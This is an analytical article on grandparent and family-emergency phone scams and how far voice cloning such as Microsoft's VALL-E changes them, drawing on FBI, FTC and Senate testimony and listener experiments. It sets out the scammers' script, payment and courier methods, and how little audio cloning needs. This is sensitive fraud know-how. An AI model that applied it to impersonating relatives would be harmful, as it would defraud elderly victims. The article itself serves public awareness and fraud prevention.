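# Voice-cloning grandparent scams as an early case of generative-AI misuse

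## How the family-emergency scam works, and what a cloned voice adds

In a family-emergency scam, a caller seeks money by posing as a relative in urgent trouble or as someone acting for that relative. When the target is a grandparent, American police and journalists call it a grandparent scam. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects fraud reports from the public, has received complaints about it since 2008, according to an FBI warning that East County Magazine reprinted in *The Grandparent Scam* (2012). Since 2023, the scam has also been a standard example of harm from generative AI. Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording, and officials and campaigners warn that criminals use it to impersonate the grandchild. To judge that warning, we need to know how much the scam ever depended on the caller sounding like the relative.

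### The script

The caller often starts without knowing which grandchild to impersonate. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Scams Targeting Grandparents* gives a typical opening: "Hi Grandma/Grandpa! Do you know who this is?" If the grandparent answers with a name, the caller adopts it. The caller then claims to be in trouble far from home, usually because of an arrest or a car accident. The Internet Crime Complaint Center's *Telephone Scam Alleging a Relative Is in a Financial or Legal Crisis* (April 2014) lists Canada, Mexico, Haiti, Guatemala and Peru among the places callers claimed to be calling from.

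The "grandchild" speaks only briefly. A second person then takes over, or calls a few minutes later, posing as a lawyer, a police officer or an embassy official. This person can discuss bail and case numbers at length, and nobody in the family knows what he or she should sound like.

Both callers press for speed and secrecy. The grandchild begs the grandparent not to tell the parents, and the lawyer may add that a court has imposed a "gag order". The grandparent could easily expose the fraud with a call-back check, which means hanging up and calling the relative on a number they already have, or by asking for an agreed family password. A grandparent who has promised to tell no one is less likely to try either.

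Finally, the callers ask for payment by a method that is hard to reverse. In her *Opening Statement* to a Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins (2014) described victims buying a prepaid debit card at a local shop and reading the code on the back to the caller, who could then move the money. Other victims wired the money or posted cash. If the first payment arrives, the callers usually ask for more.

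Thomas and Elfriede Flavin, a retired couple in their seventies, were defrauded this way in September 2018. *Prepared testimony of Erika Flavin* (2019), by their daughter, includes the couple's own account. A young man rang claiming to be their grandson Michael and said he was in jail in Tennessee after a drunk-driving accident. He asked Elfriede to keep it secret and gave her the number of a "public defender", who wanted $10,000 in cash, wrapped in carbon paper and sent by FedEx. Two days later the lawyer rang to say that a pregnant woman in the other car had lost her baby and that bail was now $50,000. The couple sent more. A third payment, of $30,544, was supposedly for damage to the vehicles. Thomas's bank had him sign a statement that nobody was taking advantage of him, which he did because he believed he was under a court order. The Flavins had lost $80,544 by the time the fraud ended,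 when the lawyer asked for another $20,000 and they rang their daughter, Michael's mother.

*The Grandparent Scam*, a 2014 Pacific Standard article by the journalist Shirley Streshinsky, gives a rare account from the criminals' side. She interviewed a jailed member of the Montreal trade, whom she calls Yvan. He told her that a unit could have as few as four people working the phones, with one playing the grandchild and another the lawyer. They bought lists of, for instance, people over 65 with assets of $100,000 or more, and needed 10 or 20 calls to get one hit. Yvan said studying families on Facebook first took too much time, so they didn't do it, although a Canadian fraud official had told Streshinsky that scammers did. He said the callers had no idea where the grandchild was unless the victim told them.

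Yvan is a single source, and by his own description he was a middleman who was no good on the phone. But prosecutors have since described much the same organisation. In August 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, alleged in *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme* that call centres in the Dominican Republic employed "openers" to play the grandchild from a written script and "closers" to play the lawyer, and kept a running scoreboard of each person's earnings. Investigators identified more than 400 victims, with an average age of 84 and losses of over $5 million. Some were told, as the Flavins had been seven years earlier, that a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash.

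### The scam before cloning

In July 2014 Roger W., an 81-year-old from Cincinnati, was the first witness at a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing on phone scams. He withheld his surname for fear of attracting other fraudsters. The committee's *Senate Aging Committee Examines "Grandparent" Phone Scams* reports that a caller posing as his grandson rang the previous December, said he had been arrested for speeding and drug possession, and passed the phone to a "police officer". Roger W. and his wife bought a money card at a shop for the bail and sent the funds. Soon afterwards they reached their real grandson on his cellphone. They lost $7,000 in all.

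His case was ordinary. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of The Federal Trade Commission* (2014), presented to the committee, lists 30,441 complaints about callers posing as family or friends between January 2012 and the end of May 2014, with reported losses of $42.1 million. The committee also cited a larger FTC figure of more than 127,000 complaints in 2013, but that covers impostor scams of every kind, including callers who posed as government agencies and businesses. Even the narrower count understates the problem, because most victims never complain. Daniel Williams of the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre told Pacific Standard that when police seized fraudsters' lists of victims, his staff would find about three of every 130 names in their complaint database.

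Very few of the callers went to prison. The trade magazine Financial Advisor reported that Joseph Campbell, the FBI's witness, could cite only one federal prosecution of a grandparent scammer in the previous three years. Collins replied that the number of victims would not really fall until a lot of the perpetrators were in jail. Campbell's answer was probably an undercount, since a footnote in the FTC statement cites an indictment that the FBI itself had announced in October 2012 and a California case of July 2013 against five people. Still, the subject was plainly not a priority, as the written *Statement of Joseph S. Campbell* (2014) covers reverse mortgages, Nigerian letters and health care fraud but not the grandparent scam. Because there were so few prosecutions, there are few court records of how the callers worked, and what is known about the scam before cloning comes largely from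 victims and the occasional informant like Yvan.

The caller's voice often didn't quite match the grandson's, so the caller had an excuse ready. Elfriede Flavin's caller did not sound like her grandson and blamed a broken nose, the Associated Press (2019) reported. Richard Muller, an emeritus professor of engineering at Berkeley and Streshinsky's neighbour, was told that an airbag had smashed his grandson's mouth, and he wired $1,950. These excuses were common enough for the FTC (2019) to describe them as a technique, in which callers claimed injuries from a car accident, often a broken nose, or sobbed uncontrollably to "explain away a voice that might not sound quite right".

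Other victims noticed nothing wrong with the caller's voice. In the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's warning video *Grandparent Scam PSA* (2019), a woman says of the man who called her, "Sounded exactly like him." The video came out nearly four years before Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a model that imitates a voice from a three-second recording. The postal inspector in the video describes a scammer who gathers a few facts about a person and makes up a story. Evidently, a frightened listener who expects to hear a grandson can mistake a stranger's voice for his. Anyone who now reports that a caller sounded exactly like a relative may therefore have heard either a cloned voice or an ordinary impostor.

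Experiments on telephone listening make her mistake less surprising. *Change deafness* (Jarrett, 2011) describes phone interviews, supposedly about memories of smells, in which the psychologist Kimberly Fenn and her team replaced the interviewer with another woman after the third question. One participant in 16 noticed in the first experiment, and one in 24 in the second. Nine of 12 noticed when warned beforehand that the voice might change, and 11 of 12 noticed without a warning when a man replaced the woman. People on the phone pay attention to what the speaker is saying and largely take the speaker's identity for granted. However, the interviewers were strangers, and a grandmother has known her grandson's voice for years, so we can't infer from these experiments how often she would be fooled.

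The fraud was also growing without voice cloning. The FTC reported in December 2018 that people had lost $41 million to family and friend impostors in the previous 12 months, up from $26 million the year before. That is a rise of more than half, so a similar rise in a later year would not by itself be evidence of cloning.

### What voice cloning is

Voice cloning uses a machine-learning model to produce new speech that sounds like a particular person. The survey *Voice Cloning* (2025) treats it as a branch of text-to-speech, the technology that reads written words aloud. An ordinary text-to-speech system has one voice or a small set of them. A cloning system takes the words to be spoken and a recording of a real person, called a sample, and produces those words in something close to that person's voice, even if the person never said them.

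The older way to clone a voice is to train an existing model further on recordings of the target, so each new voice takes some data and work. Few-second cloning skips that stage. Its developers train the model once, on a large number of speakers, and it learns in general how voices differ. A user then supplies a short sample of someone who was not in the training data, and the model imitates that voice without retraining. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning. It appeals to fraudsters because a clip from social media or a voicemail greeting might be enough.

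### What a clone could change

A cloned voice bears on the opening of the call, when the grandparent decides whether this is really the grandchild. A caller with a good clone has no need of the broken nose. The clone might also win over people who would have hung up on a stranger, and it could widen the pool of victims. Yvan thought that grandparents made good targets mainly because they tend to live at a distance from their grandchildren and do not follow their daily lives. Parents who speak to a child every day should be harder to fool with an actor, and a clone might fool them. (Actors did sometimes manage it. One of Collins's constituents wired $1,500 to a man who claimed to be her son.)

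Most of the scam's work is in other tasks, such as finding the victim, and cloning makes that task harder. Yvan's crews could ring anyone on a list because the victim supplied the grandchild's name. A caller using a clone must first know who the grandchild is and have a recording of their voice and the right grandparent's number. If one plain call in 10 or 20 gets a hit, as Yvan's figures suggest, even a clone that never failed would save the crew only about 10 or 20 calls per hit. The research would be worthwhile only if it took less time than those calls. Cloning could be worth more if victims who are more fully convinced send more money, or if software does the searching; Yvan said that an efficient way to use social media would be "a bonanza".

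Conversation is a further difficulty, because a cloned voice doesn't give the caller the grandchild's knowledge. One Maine grandfather had already lost $1,800 to a "grandson" stranded in Nicaragua, and had withdrawn another $4,000, when he asked the caller where he was born and who his mother was. The caller couldn't answer, and a perfect imitation of the grandson's voice wouldn't have helped. A bank teller had urged the grandfather to ask more questions, Collins wrote in the Piscataquis Observer. Text-to-speech also causes awkward pauses, since someone has to type each reply or prepare it in advance, although software that converts a live caller's speech into another voice avoids these pauses. The script already limits the problem, since the grandchild needs only a few tearful sentences before the lawyer takes over. The lawyer then does most of the persuading, in a voice that doesn't have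 to match anyone's.

Scammers who clone a voice also still have to collect the money. In the Massachusetts case, the callers allegedly had victims hand packages of cash to rideshare drivers, who didn't know what they were carrying and delivered them to "runners" nearby. The IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) describes a larger case, in which call centres around Montreal allegedly took more than $21 million from elderly Americans between 2021 and June 2024. People posing as bail bondsmen allegedly went to victims' homes to pick up the cash. Prosecutors had charged seven more people by May 2026, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026). Collecting money this way requires couriers, addresses and money launderers, which also give the police leads to follow.

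A cloned voice could make one step of an already profitable fraud more convincing, though it would take some preparation. Whether it does so in practice depends on two questions that public discussion tends to confuse, including at the hearing on AI and scams that the same Senate committee held in November 2023. The first is whether someone with a few seconds of audio can clone a voice well enough to fool a relative over the phone, which researchers can test with models and listeners. The second is how often criminals actually do this. Answering it requires establishing that a particular call used a cloned voice, and that the victim wasn't hearing a human actor or simply what they expected to hear. Even if cloning works well enough, callers who already succeeded by sobbing and claiming a broken nose may not have bothered to switch to it.

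## Laboratory evidence that a few seconds of audio are enough

The FTC held a workshop on voice cloning on 28 January 2020, three years before the Center for Humane Technology took up cloning from a few seconds of audio. According to the FTC's event page, *You Don't Say* (2020), researchers could already make a "near-perfect voice clone" from less than five seconds of audio, and this might make grandparent scams harder to spot. Mona Sedky, a Justice Department attorney on one of the panels, saw another attraction of cloning for criminals. The government-technology news site MeriTalk reported her saying that they would rather not talk to their victims because they "leave fingerprints" when they do. A cloned voice would at least keep the caller's own voice out of the evidence.

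"Near-perfect" was probably an overstatement for 2020. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) write that two systems from 2018 produced good results from three-second samples, but only for speakers like those in the training data. They report that with unfamiliar speakers, the cloning systems before theirs sounded much less natural and much less like the person being cloned. The person whose voice a fraudster wants to clone would nearly always be an unfamiliar speaker. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, built VALL-E to address this weakness.

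### How VALL-E copies a voice

VALL-E predicts the next piece of sound much as a chatbot's language model predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it. An existing audio compression program called EnCodec first converts the sound into a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, which VALL-E needs in order to make these predictions.

EnCodec cuts a recording into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes, choosing each code from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough approximation of the frame. The second corrects part of the error that the first left, the third corrects part of what remains, and so on. The early codes capture broad properties such as who is speaking, and the later ones add fine detail. In the paper's own example, a ten-second recording becomes 750 frames of eight codes each. A three-second sample therefore comes to

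3 seconds × 75 frames × 8 codes = 1,800 codes.

Picking one entry out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so the whole sample fits into 18,000 bits, or just over two kilobytes, about as much data as a page of plain text.

The user gives VALL-E the sample, its transcript and the new words to be spoken. One model produces the first code of each new frame in order, continuing from the sample's codes as if the same person had kept talking. A second model fills in the remaining seven codes, using the sample again to keep the voice consistent. EnCodec then converts the codes into sound. VALL-E can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio because its models don't have to change for a new speaker.

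Two kilobytes can't hold everything about how a person talks, so the rest has to come from training. Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings by about 7,000 speakers, while earlier systems had used at most 600 hours. In effect, the model has already learned many ways a voice can sound, and the sample is needed only to select among them. When the researchers ran the model that generates the first codes without the sample, a speaker-recognition program's similarity score for the output fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

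### How good the copies were

Wang and colleagues had people rate how much VALL-E's speech resembled the real speaker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Clones of 40 audiobook readers averaged 4.38, compared with 4.50 for real recordings of the same readers and 3.45 for the best earlier system. The clones did worse on a second collection of speakers with more varied accents, scoring 3.81 compared with 4.29 for the real recordings. Listeners thought the real audiobook readers sounded slightly more natural than the clones, but they had no significant preference in the second collection.

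These results are strong, but only six people rated the similarity, and they were judging strangers' voices. The speech was also mostly calm reading, unlike the sobbing of a teenager in trouble. VALL-E tends to keep the emotion and even the room echo of its sample, so a clip from a cheerful video would be poorly suited to faking a call from jail. A speech-recognition program got 5.9% of the words in VALL-E's output wrong, against 2.2% for real recordings, and the researchers noticed that some words were unclear, doubled or missing.

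The paper ends with a short warning that people might misuse the model for "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker", and suggests that a detector could recognise its output. Microsoft published no code with the paper. AI Business guessed in *Microsoft's VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* that the risk of impersonation was the reason, but Wang and colleagues gave none.

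Microsoft's researchers describe *VALL-E 2* (2024) as the first few-second system to reach human parity on both of these collections, meaning that its speech scored at least as well as real recordings. According to The Decoder's news report *VALL-E 2*, three seconds of audio were enough, although ten-second samples gave audibly better results. Microsoft called the system "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. The company was nonetheless selling a similar tool by August 2025, when Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud* reported that customers of Microsoft's Azure speech service could replicate a voice from a few seconds of speech.

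Voice clones made from a few seconds of speech were easier to understand than the original speakers when there was background noise, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026). Listeners understood 67.5% of the cloned words and 54.1% of the human ones, and elderly volunteers also found the clones easier to understand, as PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reported. This would help a caller whose target is hard of hearing. It also means the clones were not exact copies of the original voices.

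### What listeners can tell

The developers' scores show how closely a clone resembles the original voice. Independent researchers have used much larger groups to test the separate question of whether people mistake the clone for the real person.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that then cost as little as $5 a month. They based each clone on the speaker's answers to two recording prompts. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one was a clone, the median listener still answered "same"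 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so the listeners weren't simply answering "same" to every pair.

Clones did less well in a larger experiment. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. They made each clone from a single recording with a newer commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3, and the clips in the experiment averaged about 12 seconds. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time, but they matched two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time. The real clips came from different interviews and podcasts, and people's voices vary from one occasion to another, whereas Barrington and colleagues' speakers had all recorded themselves through one web application. The 59% therefore reflects how hard it is to match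 unfamiliar voices as well as flaws in the clones. In both experiments, listeners accepted a clone somewhat less often than a real recording and far more often than a recording of another person.

Tang and Groh also paired real recordings of different speakers of the same sex, age bracket and broad accent group. In 26% of answers about these pairs, listeners took the two speakers for one person. So even before voice cloning, an impersonator of roughly the right age and accent had a fair chance of passing for the grandson, at least with a listener who didn't know him.

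Other experiments have tested whether cloned voices sound human. Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people, half of the clips real and half cloned. The listeners recognised 61% of the clones as artificial and 67% of the real voices as real, when guessing would have given 50%. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found an even smaller difference. Their 50 British listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, and in a repeat with 50 new listeners the figures were 70% and 72%. But these clones were made from around four minutes of speech per person, and the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cloning can be convincing, but little evidence that three seconds of audio are enough. Practice may not help listeners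 much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to cloned voices without making them better at identifying them.

The identity experiments are more relevant to the family-emergency scam, because someone who picks up the phone to a crying grandchild is wondering what has happened rather than whether the voice is synthetic.

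### From strangers to a parent on the phone

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging unfamiliar voices. Parents know their child's voice extremely well, and there is good reason to think this helps them detect a clone. Lavan and colleagues warn that a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to someone with a detailed knowledge of the original. Consistent with this, brain recordings by Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) suggest that people hold a finer-grained picture of a personally familiar voice than of one they have learned only in a laboratory.

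The closest experiment is reported in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025). Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then had 47 of these people and 47 strangers rate the clones and the recordings for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. The strangers tended to rate the clones above the recordings, while the friends rated them lower or about the same, so the friends evidently heard something that the strangers missed. However, the researchers had asked for impressions, and a friend could find a clone slightly less trustworthy without ever doubting whose voice it was. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), a study of cloned voices for artificial characters, participants often recognised the familiar person whose voice had been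 cloned. The paper also concludes from earlier work that a clone can pass for the right person and still fall short of the voice the listener remembers.

The listener's age may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Lavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which older adults were less sensitive to AI speech than younger ones and found it more natural. *VoiceMorph* (2025), an experiment with altered versions of people's own voices, found that older participants' voices could be altered more before they stopped recognising themselves. The experiment had only 21 participants, and the result barely reached statistical significance. Barrington and colleagues, whose listeners were as old as 77 but averaged 35, found no effect of age.

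The call itself favours the fraudster. The listeners in these experiments only had to judge voices, and Barrington and colleagues expect people in real situations to pay less attention and be easier to fool. A telephone line also cuts out part of the sound, which may hide a clone's flaws along with the details a parent would recognise. The cloned speech can also be short and scripted. Barrington and colleagues found signs that people judge longer and unscripted speech more accurately, and they suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, but the "grandchild" hands over to the "lawyer" before most families would get that far.

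Other differences between the tests and a real scam call make a clone easier for a parent to detect. A laboratory can choose clean samples and discard bad output, while a fraudster has to use whatever audio is available. Microsoft notes that VALL-E's likeness to the speaker depends on the length and quality of the sample and on background noise. The cloned speech in the tests was also calmer than the scam script requires.

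No researcher in these experiments called an unsuspecting parent using a clone of their own child's voice, and it isn't obvious how one could do so ethically. The 83% and 59% figures therefore don't show how many parents would be fooled, but they make it very hard to believe that almost none would be. Victims had already accepted a stranger's voice because the caller claimed to have a broken nose, and even a rough clone would sound more like their relative than a stranger does.

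### The argument in "The AI Dilemma"

The best-known argument that few-second cloning was a sign of wider danger came from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group. In their March 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, they described a technology "really out in the last three months". Raskin said it needed "just three seconds of somebody's voice" and could then continue talking as that person. He played a clip that switched partway through from a real speaker to the computer, and asked the audience, "You can't tell, right?"

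He then imagined a stranger recording a little of a child's voice over the phone, then using it to call the parents and ask for the child's social security number. He said that within a week of their thinking up this example, it turned out that other people had "figured it out too and started scamming people", but he gave no details of a case. Harris compared voice checks, such as telling your bank who you are over the phone, to "all these locks that are locking all the doors in our society", and said that AI had just unlocked them. Raskin said that "this is the year that all content-based verification breaks" and that institutions had not begun to think about it.

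Harris and Raskin didn't set their reasoning out formally, but it seems to need each of these steps:

1. Software can reproduce a person's voice from about three seconds of speech.
2. Strangers can get three seconds of almost anyone's speech.
3. Software of this kind reaches criminals.
4. People who know the speaker can't reliably tell the copy from the person.
5. Criminals use it widely, and voice checks fail before families and institutions have replaced them.

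VALL-E directly supports the claim that three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, and later systems do better. A stranger could plausibly obtain a few seconds of someone's speech, since many people post videos or answer calls from unknown numbers. Microsoft did not release VALL-E, but this made little difference to the availability of voice cloning once other companies sold it by subscription, whatever safeguards they added.

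The claim that relatives can't tell a clone from the real voice is much less secure, and Raskin's clip didn't support it. His audience heard an unknown person reading a literary sentence, so they could judge whether the join was smooth but had no memory of the speaker to compare it with. Even strangers don't always accept a clone; Tang and Groh's listeners rejected 41% of the matches in 2026. Still, Harris and Raskin's argument doesn't require perfect clones. If parents accept clones at anything like the rate strangers do, recognising a voice is no longer a safe way to decide whether to send money.

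"All content-based verification" seems to mean judging who someone is from how they sound or look, and cloning does undermine that. Calling back or asking for a family password doesn't depend on the voice, so a better clone doesn't help a scammer pass either check. Recognizing a voice was already weak protection against this scam, since many grandparents had been fooled by people pretending to be their grandchildren without cloning.

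### Does a demonstration show use?

The last step, from what software can do to what criminals will do, is the hardest to support with laboratory evidence. *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, notes that the system had caused no documented harm because nobody outside could use it. In 2020 the FTC had described near-perfect clones made from under five seconds of audio, yet in 2023 Harris and Raskin still presented three-second cloning as new and predicted that verification would break that year. Evidently we can't tell from a demonstration when the harm will come, or whether scam crews that already do well with actors will switch to cloned voices.

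The best reply is that a warning can only prevent harm if it comes before the evidence. Harris borrowed the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about skating to where the puck is going to be. On its page for the talk, the Center for Humane Technology adds that the burden of proof should fall on the makers of AI rather than on citizens. This position is reasonable when the tool is cheap, the criminals already exist and the precaution takes a family one phone call. It is a weaker argument for expensive measures, because their justification depends on how much extra fraud cloning causes.

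At least one deceptive phone call has also been firmly traced to a cloned voice. In January 2024, a recorded call in President Biden's voice told Democratic voters in New Hampshire, estimated in the tens of thousands, not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, had paid a magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the audio with ElevenLabs, and that Kramer was fined $6 million. The case shows that people will use commercial cloning to deceive over the phone. But it differs from a grandparent scam in that hours of Biden's speech are publicly available, the message was a recording that didn't have to answer questions, and the call didn't impersonate a relative in trouble.

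Investigators could also trace the New Hampshire call because thousands of people received the same message and the man who made it was identified. A family-emergency call goes to one household, and usually the only record of the voice is what a frightened person remembers. Real uses of cloning can therefore easily go unproved, so a shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that criminals aren't using it, though it isn't evidence that they are.

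## Testimony, complaint figures and court cases

The Senate Special Committee on Aging heard testimony on scammers' use of artificial intelligence on 16 November 2023, nine years after it heard from Roger W. The transcript, *Modern Scams* (2024), contains several accounts by people who heard what sounded like a relative in distress on the phone and then found that the relative was safe.

### The 2023 hearing

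The first witness was Gary Schildhorn, a corporate lawyer from Philadelphia. He wrote in *Modern Scams* (Schildhorn, 2023) that he was driving to his office in February 2020 when he answered a call and heard his son Brett crying. The caller said he had crashed into a pregnant woman's car, broken his nose and been arrested. He asked Schildhorn to call a public defender named Barry Goldstein. When Schildhorn promised to call straight back, the caller said that wasn't possible because "they took my phone".

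Goldstein called Schildhorn almost immediately and gave him a number for the courthouse. The man who answered confirmed the case number and said that bail was $90,000 and Schildhorn had to pay a tenth of it. Goldstein wanted him to deposit the $9,000 at a kiosk, which Schildhorn later learned was a bitcoin machine, and said he was leaving for the airport in two hours. On the way to the bank, Schildhorn called his daughter-in-law and asked her to tell Brett's office about the accident. Brett, who was at work, made a video call to his father, pointed to his nose and told him it was a scam.

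The committee also played a film of other parents who thought they had heard a daughter crying. Terry Holtzapple, from rural Pennsylvania, recalled that the caller said only "mom, mom, mom" and that his wife replied, "Leanne, Leanne, what is the matter?" He thought the caller sounded exactly like their daughter, but his wife had supplied the name, as victims did in the old version of the scam.

Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother of four, heard a voice she believed was her 15-year-old daughter's, sobbing that "bad men" had her. A man then demanded $1 million, which he lowered to $50,000. Senator Mark Kelly told the committee that the man planned to collect the cash in a van. DeStefano's husband found the girl, who was with him and did not know what was happening.

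The senators and expert witnesses assumed that scammers were cloning voices and focused on how to respond. The chairman, Bob Casey, said scammers had been using AI to make their schemes more convincing. Steve Weisman, who teaches white-collar crime at Bentley University, said the family-emergency scam was about 14 years old and that AI was making it worse. He said a scammer needed "as little as 30 seconds" of audio, which could come from TikTok or a voicemail greeting. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, agreed that many of these scams predated AI but argued that AI made deceptive material cheaper to produce and easier to aim at particular people. He wanted Congress to set national standards before the states adopted differing standards of their own.

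Tahir Ekin, who studies fraud detection at Texas State University, thought losses were rising because scammers were becoming more sophisticated and the response was lagging. He wanted banks and agencies to use AI to flag unusual payments. Mike Braun, the committee's senior Republican, also saw AI as a defence and worried that heavy-handed federal rules would stifle it. Weisman supported regulation but pointed out that scammers may largely ignore it, so he wanted regulators to help people check what is authentic.

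Casey said at the hearing that fraud had cost Americans $9 billion in 2022, with older people reporting more than $1.6 billion of it. Weisman said older people's true losses might be as high as $48.4 billion, and Ekin cited an 81% rise in a year. These figures cover all kinds of fraud, including fake investments and romance scams. None of the speakers estimated in their opening statements how many callers had used a cloned voice, so the evidence for cloning came from the families.

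### How the families knew

Schildhorn told the committee he had no doubt that the voice was his son's, down to "the exact cadence with which he speaks". AI was "the only conclusion" he could come up with for how the scammers got it. But actors had often left people equally certain that they were hearing a relative, so his certainty doesn't establish that the scammers used AI. The ABA Journal's *Eckert Seamans lawyer warns about voice fakers*, published in 2020, reported only that he suspected AI. Neither that article nor his testimony mentions a recording of the call or a forensic test. The Philadelphia police declined to act because he had lost no money, and the FBI told him that the scammers' phones were untraceable.

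Several details of the call suggest an actor. The caller used the familiar excuse of a broken nose. Schildhorn also said the caller used "words that he would use", but cloning software copies only the sound of a voice, and someone else has to choose the words. After the Philadelphia press covered his story, he heard from 20 to 25 people around the country who had lost money to "Barry Goldstein". A crew that used the same lawyer's name with so many families was probably following a script, and cloning would have required a separate recording for each family. Cloning a voice from a few seconds of audio was also still unreliable in early 2020. The crew could have cloned Brett's voice from a longer recording and kept its old script, but an actor seems more likely.

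DeStefano's case is harder to judge. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *AI kidnapping scam targets Arizona mother*, she told lawmakers in June 2023 that when she first heard the sobbing she "thought nothing of it" and casually asked her daughter what had happened. She had therefore accepted the voice before anyone threatened her, so fear of a kidnapping can't explain her mistake. But she had heard only a few sobbed words, and impostors were already using sobs to disguise their voices. Kelly stated as fact to the committee that scammers had used AI, and said the police had told DeStefano they could do nothing because no money had changed hands.

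A call in Delaware in 2018 followed almost the same course. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *His son 'has been kidnapped.'* describes how Arthur Halprin, an 82-year-old retired physics professor, answered his phone and heard, "Dad, please help me!" A man then said he was holding Halprin's son at gunpoint and wanted $5,000. Halprin drove to the bank in his slippers, withdrew the money and was queuing at a Walmart to wire it to Puerto Rico when a policeman found him. Halprin's companion had already reached the son at work.

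Halprin said the caller "sounded enough like my son to me", and nobody in the article suggested cloning. His wording is more cautious than DeStefano's, and the software was much better by 2023. Still, a few words from a frightened voice convinced an intelligent man, with no sign that a computer was involved. Cloning was in the news by the time DeStefano got her call, so a parent in her position had a ready explanation for what she had heard.

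### The 2026 hearing

The committee returned to the subject on 29 July 2026. Its main witness on cloning was Deborah Del Mastro, a 64-year-old from Martinez, California. Arshad (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that a man rang her in May to say that a Mexican drug cartel had her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising, then cut it off. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work the whole time.

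Cloning is more plausible here than in Schildhorn's case. The software had improved enormously in six years, and the kidnapper needed only a short clip that he could prepare in advance, since the "daughter" never had to answer a question. But cloning is still an inference from what Del Mastro heard, though journalists reported it with growing confidence. In May, ABC's headline called the AI "suspected" (Leib, 2026, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*). After the hearing, Retirement Living's *Senate hearing exposes growing threat of AI-assisted fraud targeting seniors* reported that scammers had "apparently" cloned the voice. Fortune's headline in October stated the cloning as fact, although the article says only that the police were investigating.

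Schildhorn's story also became more certain in the retelling. He said in 2020 that he suspected a voice clone, but Casey introduced the story in 2023 as a call from "a voice clone of his son". The lawyer Matthew Ferraro was more careful at the 2026 hearing. In *The AI Deception Machine*, Ferraro (2026) described a Pennsylvania attorney, evidently Schildhorn, who was fooled in February 2020 by "what he believed was" a clone. Ferraro called this the earliest example he knew of, but the use of a clone remains unconfirmed.

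The other witnesses focused mostly on scale. Benda (2026), speaking for the American Bankers Association, told the committee that generative AI was "industrializing" traditional scams rather than replacing them. He said a cloned voice can remove one of the victim's main reasons for doubting a family-emergency call. He also reported that the average number of bank-impersonation scams at 14 large banks rose 150% between 2024 and 2025. Those callers pretend to be from the victim's bank, so they don't need to imitate a particular relative.

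Writing for the Consumer Federation of America in *The AI Deception Machine*, Winters (2026) argued that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which he dated to the end of 2023. The FBI totals he cited rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.87 billion in 2025. The dollar increase was largest in the last two years, but the two-year growth rate fell from 97% to 81% to 67%, so losses grew fastest before these tools were widely available. These totals can't show how much AI, or voice cloning in particular, added to losses.

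### What the FBI counted

More specific figures came in April 2026, when the FBI published losses from AI-related scams for the first time (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and 4% of the losses. The table shows the types of fraud most relevant here, alongside the largest.

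| AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |

The FBI classifies grandparent scams as confidence and romance fraud. Fake kidnappings might fall under extortion, which the FBI defines as taking money by intimidation. The complaint counts for individual types are incomplete, since the FBI's full breakdown adds up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

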